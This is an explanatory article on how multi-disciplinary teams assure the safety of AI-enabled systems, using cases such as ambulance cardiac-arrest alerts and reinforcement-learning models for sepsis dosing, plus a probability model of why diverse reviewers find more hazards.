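# Multi-disciplinary teams in the safety assurance of AI-enabled systems

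## Safety assurance and the people who take part in it

Safety assurance uses evidence to justify confidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers have long done this for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft, and they now also do it for AI-enabled systems. These are products or services that rely partly on a machine-learning model, which is software that derives its behaviour from examples instead of written rules. The system includes the people who use the model and the setting in which they use it, so assurance needs knowledge from several professions. This includes what the engineers who trained the model know about its data and what the staff who will use it know about working on a busy night. A multi-disciplinary team brings these people together and gives them shared responsibility for one piece of safety work.

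### An accurate model in an unsafe system

Ambulance call handling is a simple example. When a person's heart stops outside hospital, a bystander rings the emergency number. The call handler has to recognise the cardiac arrest from the bystander's words, send an ambulance and talk the caller through chest compressions. In Copenhagen, cardiac arrests account for less than 1% of emergency calls, and handlers correctly identify about 75% of them, according to *To explain or not to explain?*. The Danish company Corti built a machine-learning model that analyses the conversation as it happens and alerts the handler on screen when the words suggest an arrest.

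Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested the model on live calls over 16 months. Across 169,049 calls, it identified 85.0% of the confirmed arrests, against 77.5% for the handlers. To test whether the alerts helped, the researchers showed them to handlers in a random half of the calls that the model flagged and suppressed them in the other half. Handlers recognised 93.1% of the confirmed arrests with alerts and 90.5% without, a difference that could be due to chance, and they were no faster with alerts. In 22 cases, the model raised an alert and the handler still did not recognise the arrest.

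The trial did not investigate why. Sujan, Thimbleby and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* that handlers may have lost confidence in the model because of false alarms, or may already have been so good that there was little room for improvement. False alarms were common, as about 82% of the alerts shown to handlers were for calls with no confirmed arrest. The trial may also have been too small to detect a modest benefit, because Blomberg and colleagues had sized it to detect a gain of about ten percentage points. Other evidence is scarce. The systematic review *Artificial intelligence in cardiopulmonary resuscitation* includes only three studies on recognising arrests and activating the emergency response.

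The model in Copenhagen was accurate but did not make the service measurably safer, and it would not take much more for the service to become less safe. Sujan and colleagues planned to assess the same product for the Welsh Ambulance Service. Corti had trained it on Danish, Swedish and two varieties of English, and Welsh training examples would be hard to find because few cardiac arrest calls come in Welsh. The researchers also list over-reliance among the known problems of AI in health care, since people may stop checking a technology that performs well. A handler who has seen many correct alerts might therefore be reassured when none appears during a Welsh call, and miss an arrest they would have recognised before they came to rely on the alerts. The model's average accuracy would barely change, because such calls are rare.

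### From hazard to safety case

The blank screen during a Welsh call is a hazard, a situation that could lead to harm if nobody controls it. A safety requirement is a stated property that the system must have to keep the hazard under control. In this example, the requirement might be that the screen shows plainly when the model cannot process the caller's language. Safety evidence is anything that helps establish whether the system meets the requirement, such as tests on recorded Welsh calls or simulated shifts with real handlers. A safety case brings the hazards, requirements and evidence together. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) adopts a common definition, under which a safety case sets out organised reasoning, backed by evidence, to show that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting.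 *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) divides the case into claims, the argument that supports them and the evidence behind that argument, with the assumptions stated openly.

Teams usually set numerical targets when they turn a hazard into a safety requirement. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) work through the case of a self-driving car that might miss a stop sign and enter a junction at speed. They first ask how many missed signs would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. The camera captures many frames of each sign, so the detector does not have to recognise the sign in every frame. How early it must recognise the sign depends on the car's speed and brakes. They therefore require the detector to correctly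 detect any stop sign on the car's path in 95% of frames within 80 metres. They also require false detections to stay below 1% per frame, because a car that brakes for a nonexistent sign could be hit from behind.

Engineers cannot train a model on "80 metres" directly, so Paterson and colleagues translate the requirements into a score of at least 0.90 on mean average precision, a measure that combines finding objects with placing them correctly in the image. The model must also reach that score in rain, fog and glare and for damaged signs. Tests then provide the evidence, such as a plot of how the score falls as fog thickens. All these figures are illustrative, but the process shows how many kinds of knowledge go into one requirement (driving behaviour, braking, camera frame rates, the mathematics of detection) and how an early mistake affects later steps. If 80 metres is too short for a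 wet road, the car will fail to stop at the sign even if the model scores 0.95.

### Guideword analysis and AMLAS

The chain starts with somebody noticing the hazard, and guideword analysis is a team method for doing that. It comes from the process industries, where the best-known version is HAZOP, the hazard and operability study. The team takes each step of a process in turn and asks what would happen if it went wrong in the way a set word suggests. SHARD, a later version, has five words: omission, commission, early, late and value. For the step "the model alerts the handler", omission means that no alert comes, commission that one comes without an arrest, late that it comes minutes late, and value that its content is wrong. In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), radiographers and roboticists applied the five words to every step of a robot-assisted breast-imaging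 procedure, with the radiographers explaining the expected flow and existing safety checks. The team dropped "early" and "late" for purely logical decisions, where they add little. In *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (2016), an analysis of messages between people and a robot, the word "no" produced 75 meaningful interpretations from 91 candidate deviations, compared with 28 from 91 for "early". The paper also acknowledges that no single technique can find all the hazards.

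AMLAS, the method that Hawkins and colleagues developed at the University of York, starts once the system's safety requirements exist and has six stages. In scoping, the team decides which of those requirements apply to the machine-learning component, taking account of any human who checks its output. In the second stage it rewrites them as requirements on the model, as with the stop sign. In data management it specifies and checks the data for relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. In model learning it trains the model, and in verification it tests the model on inputs that were not in the training data. In deployment it checks that the real hardware and surroundings match earlier assumptions, and sets up monitoring. Each stage produces part of an argument, and together the parts form a safety case for the component. The team may repeat stages several times, since a failed test can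 send it back to the data or the requirements. The method takes a lot of documentation. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency-braking system, counts 34 separate pieces of safety evidence.

The AMLAS argument rests on an explicit assumption that earlier, system-level work identified the right safety requirements, which Hawkins and colleagues expect to come from domain experts or regulation. The choice of team members therefore matters, because a hazard that nobody notices during that work can pass through all six stages unaddressed. Another limit is that the method focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. Paterson and colleagues claim only some evidence that AMLAS is applicable across sectors, which is a weaker claim than that it reduces harm.

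### What each profession brings and tends to miss

Machine-learning engineers know where the training data came from, what the labels mean and which inputs degrade the model. They tend to lose sight of how an error leads to an injury. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, observe that technical work on AI safety is often limited to robustness, and that technologists often fail to trace a property such as biased training data through to patient harm. An engineer in Copenhagen could have correctly reported that the model was right about 97.4% of the calls without a cardiac arrest, without knowing that the other 2.6% would fill the handlers' screens with false alarms.

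Safety engineers bring hazard analysis and the habit of checking what supports an argument. Many of them learned their trade on hand-written software, and the older standards reflect that. Adler and Klaes point out that the strictest level in those standards tolerates at most one failure in 10,000 demands, whereas models for common classification tasks misclassify between one in ten and one in a thousand inputs. A safety engineer who does not know how training works may demand evidence that nobody can produce, or may accept a test set that is too similar to the training data.

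Human factors specialists study how people, tools, tasks and organisations interact. They would ask about workload, staffing, what happens when a machine hands control back to a person, and which skills fade once the machine does the task. Projects often don't use their methods. Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025), in *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, reviewed 22 demonstration projects on AI and robotics and found that only one, the Welsh ambulance project, applied a method for understanding the wider work system, meaning the people, tasks, tools, surroundings and organisation around the AI. They argue for more human factors work, so they have a stake in the finding, but it is a simple count. However, watching people work tells human factors specialists little about the inside of a model. For example, a fault that appears only with one dialect may never occur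 during the weeks of observation.

Clinicians, call handlers, pilots and other domain practitioners know the informal checks that keep a service safe and what the records leave out. Habli and colleagues give the example of a model that works from incomplete fluid records and recommends more fluid, when a clinician can see that the patient is already waterlogged. But practitioners may not mention a step that they perform without thinking, and they know other workplaces less well than their own. Hawkins and colleagues note that models predicting deaths among intensive-care patients with COVID-19 are highly sensitive to admission criteria, which differ between hospitals.

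Security staff consider failures that someone causes on purpose, which a team working through guidewords such as "omission" and "late" can easily forget. One of the manufacturing projects in Preston and colleagues' review covered user authentication and intrusion detection together with the hazards of robots that work beside people. Security controls can also create a safety risk, for example if a control meant to keep intruders out also locks out a nurse in an emergency.

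Lawyers and ethicists ask who is responsible for harm, what the law requires and whether the risks are distributed fairly. The York researchers now formally include ethics in their BIG Argument. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World-first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI* describes how it combines an ethics argument with an argument for the whole system and AMLAS for the component. Few lawyers or ethicists can judge whether the tests behind a claimed error rate were sound. They may also rely too heavily on a rule that a human makes the final decision. Habli and colleagues argue that under such a rule the clinician must either work out the answer independently, in which case the AI adds little, or accept its advice blindly.

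The people whom the system affects, such as patients, callers and pedestrians, know what counts as harm to them, though many never use the software themselves. They also know about circumstances that the designers do not share. For example, a Welsh speaker would probably think of the language problem within minutes. However, an individual cannot tell from a single case how often the system fails or how many others it helps.

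### Ways of taking part

These people can work together in two ways. In multi-disciplinary work, each contributes from their own field and the contributions stay separate, as when a radiographer corrects the process diagram and a roboticist adds the ways the arm can fail. In interdisciplinary work, they merge their methods to produce something that belongs to no single field, such as a training penalty for clinically dangerous recommendations, which neither a clinician nor an engineer could specify alone. A multi-disciplinary team may do both kinds of work.

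Specialists also differ in how deeply they take part. In a one-off consultation, a human factors specialist comments on the design of the ambulance alert and has no part in later decisions. Under periodic review, the specialist returns at set points, such as before each release, and comments on what the others have done since the last review. A team member helps make decisions as they arise and shares responsibility for them. Membership that lasts through design, testing, deployment and use is called sustained collaboration. Independent assessment instead requires distance from the work, so the assessor examines the safety evidence but has not produced any of it and does not answer to those who did.

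Paterson and colleagues report that deploying an AI that supports the diagnosis of prostate cancer revealed hazardous conditions that nobody had identified at the design stage. In one, the model correctly classified a sample as cancerous but marked too little of the tissue. The discovery led to a review of the original hazard analysis. A pathologist who had advised only once, during design, would have had no chance to see the problem. People who stay on a team for a long time, however, come to share their colleagues' assumptions, which is the main reason for bringing in an outside assessor.

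### Trust between colleagues, and two separate histories

In discussions of AI, "trust" usually means users' attitude towards a machine. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *From Innovation to Assurance* (2025), an account of a symposium held by this York research centre, warns that both too much and too little trust in systems cause problems. The Copenhagen handler who ignores a correct alert has too little. Trust between the members of a safety team is different, and a team whose members trust each other a great deal may well conclude that users should trust the model less. Trust within the team shows in whether a data engineer will admit to a clinician that some of the labels were guesses, and whether the clinician believes the engineer's account of a test.

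AI researchers and safety engineers have had little time to build this kind of trust. Adler and Klaes, who report on a workshop of the German ExamAI project with experts from industry, accident insurers and standards bodies, write that the two research communities "have traditionally worked in isolation" and have different mindsets as a result. Safety engineers are used to rigorous process and checklists, while data scientists work empirically from data. Three years later, participants at the York symposium, over 100 people from engineering, safety and regulation, were still discussing how to bring the two cultures closer together. Both accounts come from people who promote safety cases as a way to do this, and neither measures how far apart the cultures are. Adler and Klaes also write that people with a rich background in both fields are "extremely rare". Few projects can expect to hire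 one, so most will have to combine the knowledge of several people who do not yet share a vocabulary.

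## How a multi-disciplinary team found and reduced a hazard in an AI for sepsis treatment

Researchers at the University of York and Bradford Royal Infirmary brought together a multi-disciplinary team to work on an AI for sepsis, and documented the work in detail from the first hazard to the altered model. Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure that occurs when the body's response to an infection goes wrong, and about one in five deaths worldwide involves it. Besides antibiotics, doctors give intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that narrow the blood vessels) to keep up blood pressure. Nobody knows the best doses for an individual patient, so several research groups have trained models on old hospital records to recommend them.

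*Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021) examines what could go wrong if doctors used one of these published models. Two safety engineers, one intensive care consultant and two machine-learning engineers carried out the hazard analysis. The paper does not record who contributed which point, so readers have to infer this from the content of each step.

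### The model and its place on the ward

The model uses reinforcement learning, in which a software agent learns which actions earn the most reward over time. The machine-learning engineers have to define the agent's inputs, its possible actions and what counts as success. Here the inputs were 47 facts about the patient, such as blood pressure, laboratory results and drugs already received. The agent could choose among 25 actions, each combining one of five dose levels of fluid with one of five of vasopressor. It earned 15 points if the patient was alive after 90 days and lost 15 if the patient had died, with smaller rewards along the way for improvements in organ function and blood lactate. It learned from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care stays in Boston between 2001 and 2012, without treating any patients.

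Some of these definitions depend on clinical knowledge. The earlier version of the model had counted deaths in hospital. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, a companion paper on the same model, Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020) explain that some patients who are unlikely to survive choose to go home, so a count of hospital deaths would record them as successes. They also removed the length of treatment so far from the agent's inputs, since doctors do not stop treating a patient just because treatment has gone on for a long time. An engineer with only the database could easily have left both choices unchanged.

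Before looking for hazards, the team drew a diagram of the clinical workflow, from screening a patient for sepsis to a nurse giving the drug. The doctor writes down a dose, sees the model's recommendation, and then makes the final decision. Most advisory systems show their recommendation first. The team had the doctor write down a dose first so that a later trial could measure how much the model changes doctors' minds and whether they come to over-rely on it (automation bias).

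The workflow also shows that doctors tend to set general guides for the treatment, and the nurses at the bedside make the actual adjustments. An engineer would not learn this from the database. The consultant could explain it, but the team had no nurse. It also had no human factors specialist, although the paper includes one in the minimum team for developing safe clinical applications of machine learning.

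### From a guideword to nineteen causes

At the next step, the safety engineers' main contribution was SHARD, the guideword method, which the team applied to the delivery of vasopressors. "Omission" produced the hazard that the patient receives no vasopressor, "commission" the hazard that the patient receives one unnecessarily, and "late" the hazard that the patient receives it after a delay. "Incorrect", used here in place of "value", produced three hazards: the wrong drug, a wrong single dose, and a sudden change between two consecutive doses. The team left out "early" because doctors are still investigating whether earlier vasopressors help patients with sepsis, so the decision required knowledge of that research.

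A sudden change in dose is easy to overlook because the doses before and after it may each be acceptable. Doctors know to change vasopressor doses gradually. Noradrenaline, the most common vasopressor, has a half-life of seconds or minutes, so the body responds to a new dose very quickly. A sharp drop in dose can make blood pressure collapse, and a sharp rise can cause dangerously high blood pressure or a disturbed heart rhythm. The researchers concentrated on vasopressors because fluids, which have a half-life of hours, act more slowly.

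The team then worked backwards through the workflow, from the nurse's action to the data that enter the model, and asked what could cause a sudden change or pass one on at each step. It found 19 possible causes. Six arise at the bedside, including a kinked line, a failed pump and a nurse miscalculating the dose. Three arise in the doctor's decision, such as not checking the current dose or accepting a sharp change that the model recommends. Five are in the model's design and training, and five are in the patient data, such as another patient's test results or a value entered in the wrong unit.

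One profession probably could not have written this list alone. One bedside cause is a syringe that contains only saline because someone forgot to add the drug, which a machine-learning engineer has no reason to think of. Another cause, this time in the model, is a reward function that is too coarse, which would mean little to most consultants. The guidewords gave the team a reason to put both in the same table. However, the team had no nurse, so the six bedside causes are the part of the list most likely to be incomplete.

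### Requirements, and a test that the model failed

To turn the causes into requirements, the team looked for the point in the workflow where the model's output reaches a person. The dangerous failure at that point is a recommendation to change the dose sharply. Under requirement R0, sudden changes in the recommended dose must therefore be close to clinicians' practice. Five further requirements support R0, one for each cause that lies in the model. According to the paper, writing them takes specialist knowledge of machine learning.

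| Requirement | Cause that it addresses | What the team did |
|---|---|---|
| R1: the patient features must be sufficient to control sudden changes | The features represent the patient's condition poorly | Chose 47 features, and later added the change from the previous dose |
| R2: the reward must reflect the desired clinical outcome | The reward is too coarse | Combined 90-day survival with organ function and lactate |
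| R3: the cost function must penalise hazardous behaviour | The cost function is unsuitable | Began with a standard function, and later added a penalty for large jumps |
| R4: the engineers must optimise the training settings on validation data | The settings are poor | Tuned them by hand on 2,149 patients |
| R5: recognised criteria must define the patient group | The training data are unsuitable | Used the international sepsis-3 definition |

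Unlike the stop-sign requirement, R0 gives no exact figures for how close is close enough. The team did define a dangerous change in dose, using published knowledge about noradrenaline. Doses above 0.5 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute count as high, and doctors rarely go above 1.0. The model's five dose levels have typical values of 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786. The team treated any change of more than 0.75 in one step as hazardous, which covers only a move between no vasopressor and the top level, in either direction.

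It then checked the records of 2,160 patients who were not in the model's training data and counted those with at least one such jump. There were 60 (3%) under the doses clinicians had actually given and 756 (35%) under the model's recommendations.

By this stage the engineers had marked R1 to R5 as satisfied. For R3, for instance, they had accepted a standard cost function that did not account for changes of dose. Only the test against R0, which described the behaviour that mattered to patients, showed that this was inadequate. If the team had stopped after checking the five technical requirements, it would have passed a model that produced the hazard in more than a third of patients.

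### How the engineers changed the model

The original agent treated each decision as depending on the patient's current state, so the engineers first added a feature for the change from the previous vasopressor dose. They then altered the cost function, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible:

L = E[(T − Q)²] + λ₁ · max(|Q| − 20, 0) + λ₂ · max(|V| − 0.75, 0)

Q is the model's estimate of the future reward from a given dose for a given patient, and T is the target for that estimate during training. The first term is the average squared error between them. The second was in the published model and discourages estimates beyond 20 in either direction. The third is new and encodes a clinical rule about gradual dosing. V is the recommended vasopressor dose minus the dose in the previous step. If the agent raises the dose from 0 to 0.786, the change exceeds the limit by 0.036,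 and training adds that amount multiplied by λ₂ to the loss. If the agent raises it from 0.27 to 0.786, the change is within the limit and the term adds nothing.

With the modified model, the number of patients with a dangerous jump fell by 77.5%, from 756 to 170 (8%). Jia and colleagues conclude that the model now meets R0. That conclusion is debatable because the rate is still nearly three times that of the clinicians, and nobody had set an acceptable rate in advance.

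Neither the penalty nor the test catches a change from the lowest active dose, 0.04, to the top dose, because that change is 0.746, just below the limit of 0.75. Yet it can hardly be much safer for the patient than a change of 0.786. The published counts put all changes up to 0.75 in one class, so they don't show how often this one occurs. The companion paper plots each patient's largest change and describes the new recommendations as much smoother, which is some reassurance, but it doesn't count the changes just below the limit either. To notice this gap, someone has to compare the clinical limit with the model's dose levels.

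The team also checked what the modified model relied on by training a simpler model to imitate its recommendations and measuring which patient features mattered most. A general score of organ failure ranked first, as it did for the clinicians' decisions, while sex and readmission mattered little. The engineers could produce this ranking but needed medical knowledge to confirm that it was sensible.

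### What the change cost

The companion paper reports that clinicians gave vasopressors 15% of the time, while the original model recommended them 38% of the time and the modified model 24%. The estimated reward was 7.16 for the clinicians' doses, 10.9 for the original model and 8.07 for the modified model. The safer model therefore kept only about a quarter of the original's estimated advantage over clinicians (0.91 points out of 3.74).

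It is unclear how much patients would lose by this, because the figures are not survival rates. To score the models, Jia and colleagues fitted a mathematical model of how patients respond to treatment, then calculated the reward each policy would earn in it. The data record what happened after doctors chose doses, but the database may omit some of their reasons for choosing them. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, warns that such methods assume there are no unmeasured factors of this kind, which is rarely true. The original model's advantage may therefore be smaller than the scores suggest.

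Setting the weight λ₂ involves a trade-off between fewer jumps and a higher estimated benefit, which requires judgment from more than one profession. An engineer can show how λ₂ affects both figures, but a clinician has to explain what a sudden change does to a patient, and a safety engineer has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The safety case the team built from this evidence is also partial. Its top claim is that clinicians and their tools control the risk of giving fluids and vasopressors in sepsis. The team developed the argument only for sudden changes in vasopressor dose and left open the branches for fluids and the other five vasopressor hazards. The safety case relies on barriers outside the model, such as pump alarms, nurses who check with the doctor if they are worried, and the doctor's final decision. Jia and colleagues ran no clinical trial and present the work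 as preparation for one.

### Four dangerous scenarios for the AI Clinician

In 2018, researchers at Imperial College London published the AI Clinician, a related model for the same two treatments. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) reports that it learned from 17,083 patients in the same database. It sorts each patient into one of 750 states every four hours and suggests doses for that state. Its original reward depended only on whether the patient survived for 90 days.

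Imperial then worked with York to assess the agent's safety. According to the University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022), an account by two of the Imperial researchers, the safety engineer Yan Jia noticed while applying AMLAS that no fixed rule stopped the agent from taking obviously dangerous decisions. The clinicians named situations in which a treatment would be plainly dangerous, and the AI researchers retrained the agent to avoid them.

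The clinicians' task was difficult because experts disagree on the right treatment for sepsis, though they could agree more easily on extremes. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) describes four scenarios, which expert clinicians refined over several rounds. The scenarios use mean arterial pressure (an average blood pressure) and central venous pressure (a rough guide to how full the circulation is).

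| Dangerous choice | Decision points where the situation arose | Clinicians made the choice |
|---|---|---|
| A: no vasopressor and little or no fluid, with a mean pressure below 55 mm Hg | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| B: the highest vasopressor dose, with a mean pressure above 95 | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| C: no fluid, with a mean pressure of 55 or less and a central venous pressure of 5 or less | 661 | 356 (54%) |
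| D: the highest fluid dose, with a mean pressure of at least 75, over 10 litres of accumulated fluid and a central venous pressure of at least 15 | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

The AI researchers subtracted 30 points from the reward whenever a decision in the training data matched one of these scenarios, a penalty they chose by trial and error. Across 984,269 decision points, clinicians had made 21,489 of the unsafe choices, the original AI Clinician recommended 20,079 and the retrained version recommended 18,929. Festor and colleagues describe the last figure as a 12% reduction from the clinicians' rate, but the original model had already achieved more than half of that reduction. The penalties removed 1,150, or about 6%, of the original model's unsafe recommendations.

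This is a modest improvement for a hazard that the safety engineer had described as the absence of a fixed rule. A penalty makes the agent less likely to choose an action but does not forbid it. Festor and colleagues mention that a safety constraint can also block an unsafe action. Blocking the unsafe actions in these four scenarios would bring the count to zero by definition, but it would also prevent some correct treatment. For example, doctors may deliberately keep blood pressure unusually high after certain brain haemorrhages, which scenario B would count as unsafe.

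The same difficulty affects the comparison with clinicians. Scenario A accounts for about 73% of doctors' unsafe choices. The patients in these cases had lower organ-failure scores and lower lactate, and the researchers suggested that doctors had tolerated low blood pressure because these patients were otherwise fairly well. Some may also have been dying patients whose treatment doctors had limited, although the researchers tried to exclude them. A team with no clinician might have reported that the AI was safer than doctors without asking why doctors made these choices.

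Festor and colleagues also conclude that the retraining did not significantly compromise performance. The estimated value of the policy fell from 99.5 to 90, compared with 0 for the clinicians. But the new reward includes the penalties, so some fall was inevitable and the two scores are not on the same scale. Readers cannot tell from these scores whether more or fewer patients would survive.

### How far this is evidence for teams

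Neither study compared its team with a team from a single discipline, so neither shows which hazards engineers or doctors would have found alone. The history of the models is a weak substitute. Imperial had presented the AI Clinician as the product of collaboration between AI researchers and clinician scientists, and Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* quotes one of them on training students to see AI and healthcare "as one problem, not two". Matthieu Komorowski, a clinician in that group, also co-authored the model that the York team adapted. Clinicians and AI researchers had therefore already worked together on both models before safety engineers joined, and the tests for dose jumps and extreme doses came afterwards.

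This may be because safety engineers add something that the other two professions lack. An equally plausible and simpler explanation is that people who look for dangers find some, whatever their profession. The later researchers had a finished model to examine and a project whose purpose was safety, and the effects of these advantages can't be separated from the effect of mixing disciplines using these studies alone.

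It is also unclear how much the guidewords helped the team find the hazard. The 2020 companion paper reports the dose jumps and the same two changes to the model but does not mention a guideword analysis. The team may have found the hazard with SHARD and published the modelling work first. Or a clinician may have pointed out the jumps in conversation, and the team may have done the systematic analysis afterwards to place them among the other hazards. In that case, the knowledge of several professions still mattered, but the formal method contributed less to finding the hazard.

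Both studies also used past records, so their counts show only what each model recommends when doctors choose the doses. A patient's blood pressure depends on the dose the doctor gave a few hours earlier. If the patient had received the model's dose instead, the next reading would have been different, and so would the model's next recommendation.

The test of the retrained AI Clinician was especially easy, because the researchers scored it on the same four scenarios for which they had penalised it and reported the counts for the training data. The York team tested its model on patients who were not in the training data, but it too measured the jump that it had penalised. Falls in these numbers show that the penalties influenced training, but they do not measure dangers that nobody had listed in advance. Festor and colleagues name several, such as giving a rapid infusion of fluid to a patient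 with heart failure. The retrained model also recommended low doses of vasopressor more often, and the four scenarios would not detect any harm from that.

The two studies show that a team can build clinical knowledge into the mathematics of a model and measurably change what it recommends. They also show that some steps, such as choosing the dose limit or interpreting a clinician's apparently unsafe decision, depend on someone who understands both the medicine and the model.

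### Later tests with doctors

Researchers have since studied how doctors respond to this kind of advice, which matters because the York safety case counts the doctor's final decision as a barrier. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor, paper charts and an experimenter who played the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients and, as in the York workflow, prescribed doses before and after seeing the AI's advice. According to the University of York's *Safety of the AI clinician*, two human factors experts, whose profession was missing from the 2021 hazard analysis, helped to design the protocol.

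The advice was unsafe in 76 of the 228 trials. Doctors said they would stop it in 83% of those trials, or 92% including those in which they asked for a senior opinion. They would also have stopped 29% of the safe advice. If no senior colleague were available, about one in six unsafe doses would get past the doctor. The real proportion could be higher, because the unsafe doses were extreme, the doctors were under no time pressure, and they knew that nobody had yet tested the system prospectively on patients.

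In half of the unsafe trials, the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to persuade the doctor to accept the advice. Two doctors, both junior, changed their minds and accepted an unsafe dose. In the York safety case, the nurse who raises a concern is a safeguard. The simulation shows that a colleague's influence can also lead a doctor to accept unsafe advice, though two cases are too few to estimate how often this happens.

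The researchers wrote all the advice in the experiment themselves, instead of using the retrained AI Clinician, so that every doctor would see comparable cases. The experiment therefore showed how doctors respond to dangerous recommendations, but not how often the real system would make them.

A newer study, *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), addresses both questions for a different model. It first tested the model's recommendations on the records of 6,928 patients. The recommendations scored better than the doctors' decisions overall, but the advantage disappeared in some groups of complex cases, such as patients with abnormal signs in several organ systems. The average estimates for the York model and the AI Clinician could hide the same weakness, because they combine all patients in one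 figure.

The researchers then gave each of 228 US critical care physicians up to six complex written cases. Without AI, the physicians chose one of the treatments that an expert panel judged best 47.1% of the time. With a single recommendation from the model, they did so 56.3% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. If they had always followed the recommendation, the figure would have been 31.8%. They often improved on a poor recommendation by choosing a neighbouring dose. A test of the model alone would not have shown these corrections, and would have made the combination of doctor and model look much worse than it was.

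Other physicians in the experiment saw a list of treatments to avoid. This list resembled the AI Clinician's dangerous scenarios, but the model generated it. When the list was poor, physicians chose the treatments on it only 4.1% of the time, compared with 15.5% without AI, even though some of those treatments were good. Wrongly labelling a treatment as dangerous can evidently cause harm, which is a reason to have clinicians examine the exceptions to any such list.

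Evidence from real wards is still missing. Imperial planned a first study, *AI Clinician XP1* (2022), to run the system in shadow mode, with its recommendations hidden from the doctors on duty. The registry entry for the next study, *AI Clinician XP2*, describes a bedside test with 64 participants in four British intensive care units, to prepare for a large randomised trial. That study was due to finish in June 2023, but a copy of the entry, last updated that February, now lists its status as unknown. Neither study appears to have published results. *From Protocols to Phenotypes*, a 2026 review of precision medicine in critical care, finds that most AI models for intensive care likewise remain at the development or validation stage.

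## Why different disciplines find different hazards

Neither sepsis study compared its mixed team with a team of only engineers or only doctors, so the reason to expect more from a mixed team has to come from other research. In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) used a probability model to answer a very similar question, whether two different ways of looking for faults in a program work better than the same way used twice. They think the model could also be useful outside software. If we replace techniques with people and faults with hazards, it shows when a person from a second profession finds more hazards than a second person from the first.

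### The chance that two reviewers both miss a hazard

Some hazards are harder to spot than others, and which ones are hard depends on who is looking. For each hazard, let a be the probability that reviewer A misses it and b the probability that reviewer B misses it. If the two search separately, the probability that both miss that hazard is a × b. Averaged over all the hazards, this becomes:

P(both miss) = mean(a) × mean(b) + Cov(a, b)

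The last term is the covariance of the two miss rates across hazards. It is positive if the same hazards tend to be hard for both A and B to find, and negative if those that are hard for A tend to be easy for B.

The following invented numbers illustrate the formula. Half of a system's hazards are technical and half lie in the workflow. An engineer finds 80% of the technical hazards and 10% of the workflow hazards, and a clinician does the reverse.

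| Reviewers | Technical hazards missed | Workflow hazards missed | All hazards found |
|---|---|---|---|
| One engineer | 20% | 90% | 45% |
| One clinician | 90% | 20% | 45% |
| Two engineers | 4% | 81% | 57.5% |
| One engineer and one clinician | 18% | 18% | 82% |

Each reviewer misses 55% of the hazards on average. A manager who assumes the misses are independent would multiply 0.55 by 0.55, expecting any pair to miss 30.25% of the hazards and find 69.75%. That estimate is too high for two engineers, whose misses have a covariance of +0.1225, and too low for the mixed pair, whose misses have a covariance of −0.1225. The manager would also see no reason to choose a clinician over another engineer as the second reviewer, since each finds 45% alone.

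For two reviewers of the same kind, the covariance is the variance of their miss rate across hazards, which can't be negative. Assuming independence therefore never overestimates how often both miss a hazard, and it underestimates this whenever some hazards are harder for them than others. Adding reviewers of the same kind reduces misses only slowly. In the example, it would take ten engineers to match the mixed pair, and they would still miss about 35% of the workflow hazards.

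A mixed pair is not always better. If nine in ten hazards were technical, two engineers would find 88.3% of all hazards and the mixed pair would still find 82%, even though its covariance would still be negative. In this example, the two pairs would do equally well if about 82% of hazards were technical. Littlewood and colleagues prove that one reviewer of each kind is better whenever two of either kind would do equally well and the two kinds differ in what they find hard. Otherwise, which pair is better depends on the mix of hazards, which nobody knows before the analysis.

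### An experiment on railway signalling software

Littlewood and colleagues tried the model on data from an earlier laboratory experiment. Psychologists had recruited 88 computer science students and taught them the principles of railway signalling. They then trained half the students to check code by reading it and the other half to test a program by running it. Each student looked for faults in two simulated signalling programs. The researchers had planted eight faults in each, based on mistakes they had seen at real contractors, and either method could reveal any of them. After exclusions, 27 checkers and 36 testers remained.

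The checkers missed 42.6% of the faults on average and the testers 48.3%, but they often missed different ones. Only 15% of the checkers missed one of the faults in the second program, compared with 94% of the testers. For another fault in the same program, the figures were 81% and 28%. From these individual miss rates, Littlewood and colleagues calculated the share of faults that different pairs would miss:

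| | Two checkers | Two testers | One of each | One of each, assuming independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 23.5% | 28.2% | 19.9% | 19.4% |
| Program 2 | 25.3% | 32.9% | 17.9% | 21.7% |
| Both programs | 24.4% | 30.6% | 18.9% | 20.6% |

The mixed pair did best on both programs, even on the first, where the covariance was slightly positive. Across both programs, it missed just over a fifth fewer faults than two checkers did, which is a useful gain but much smaller than the one in the invented example.

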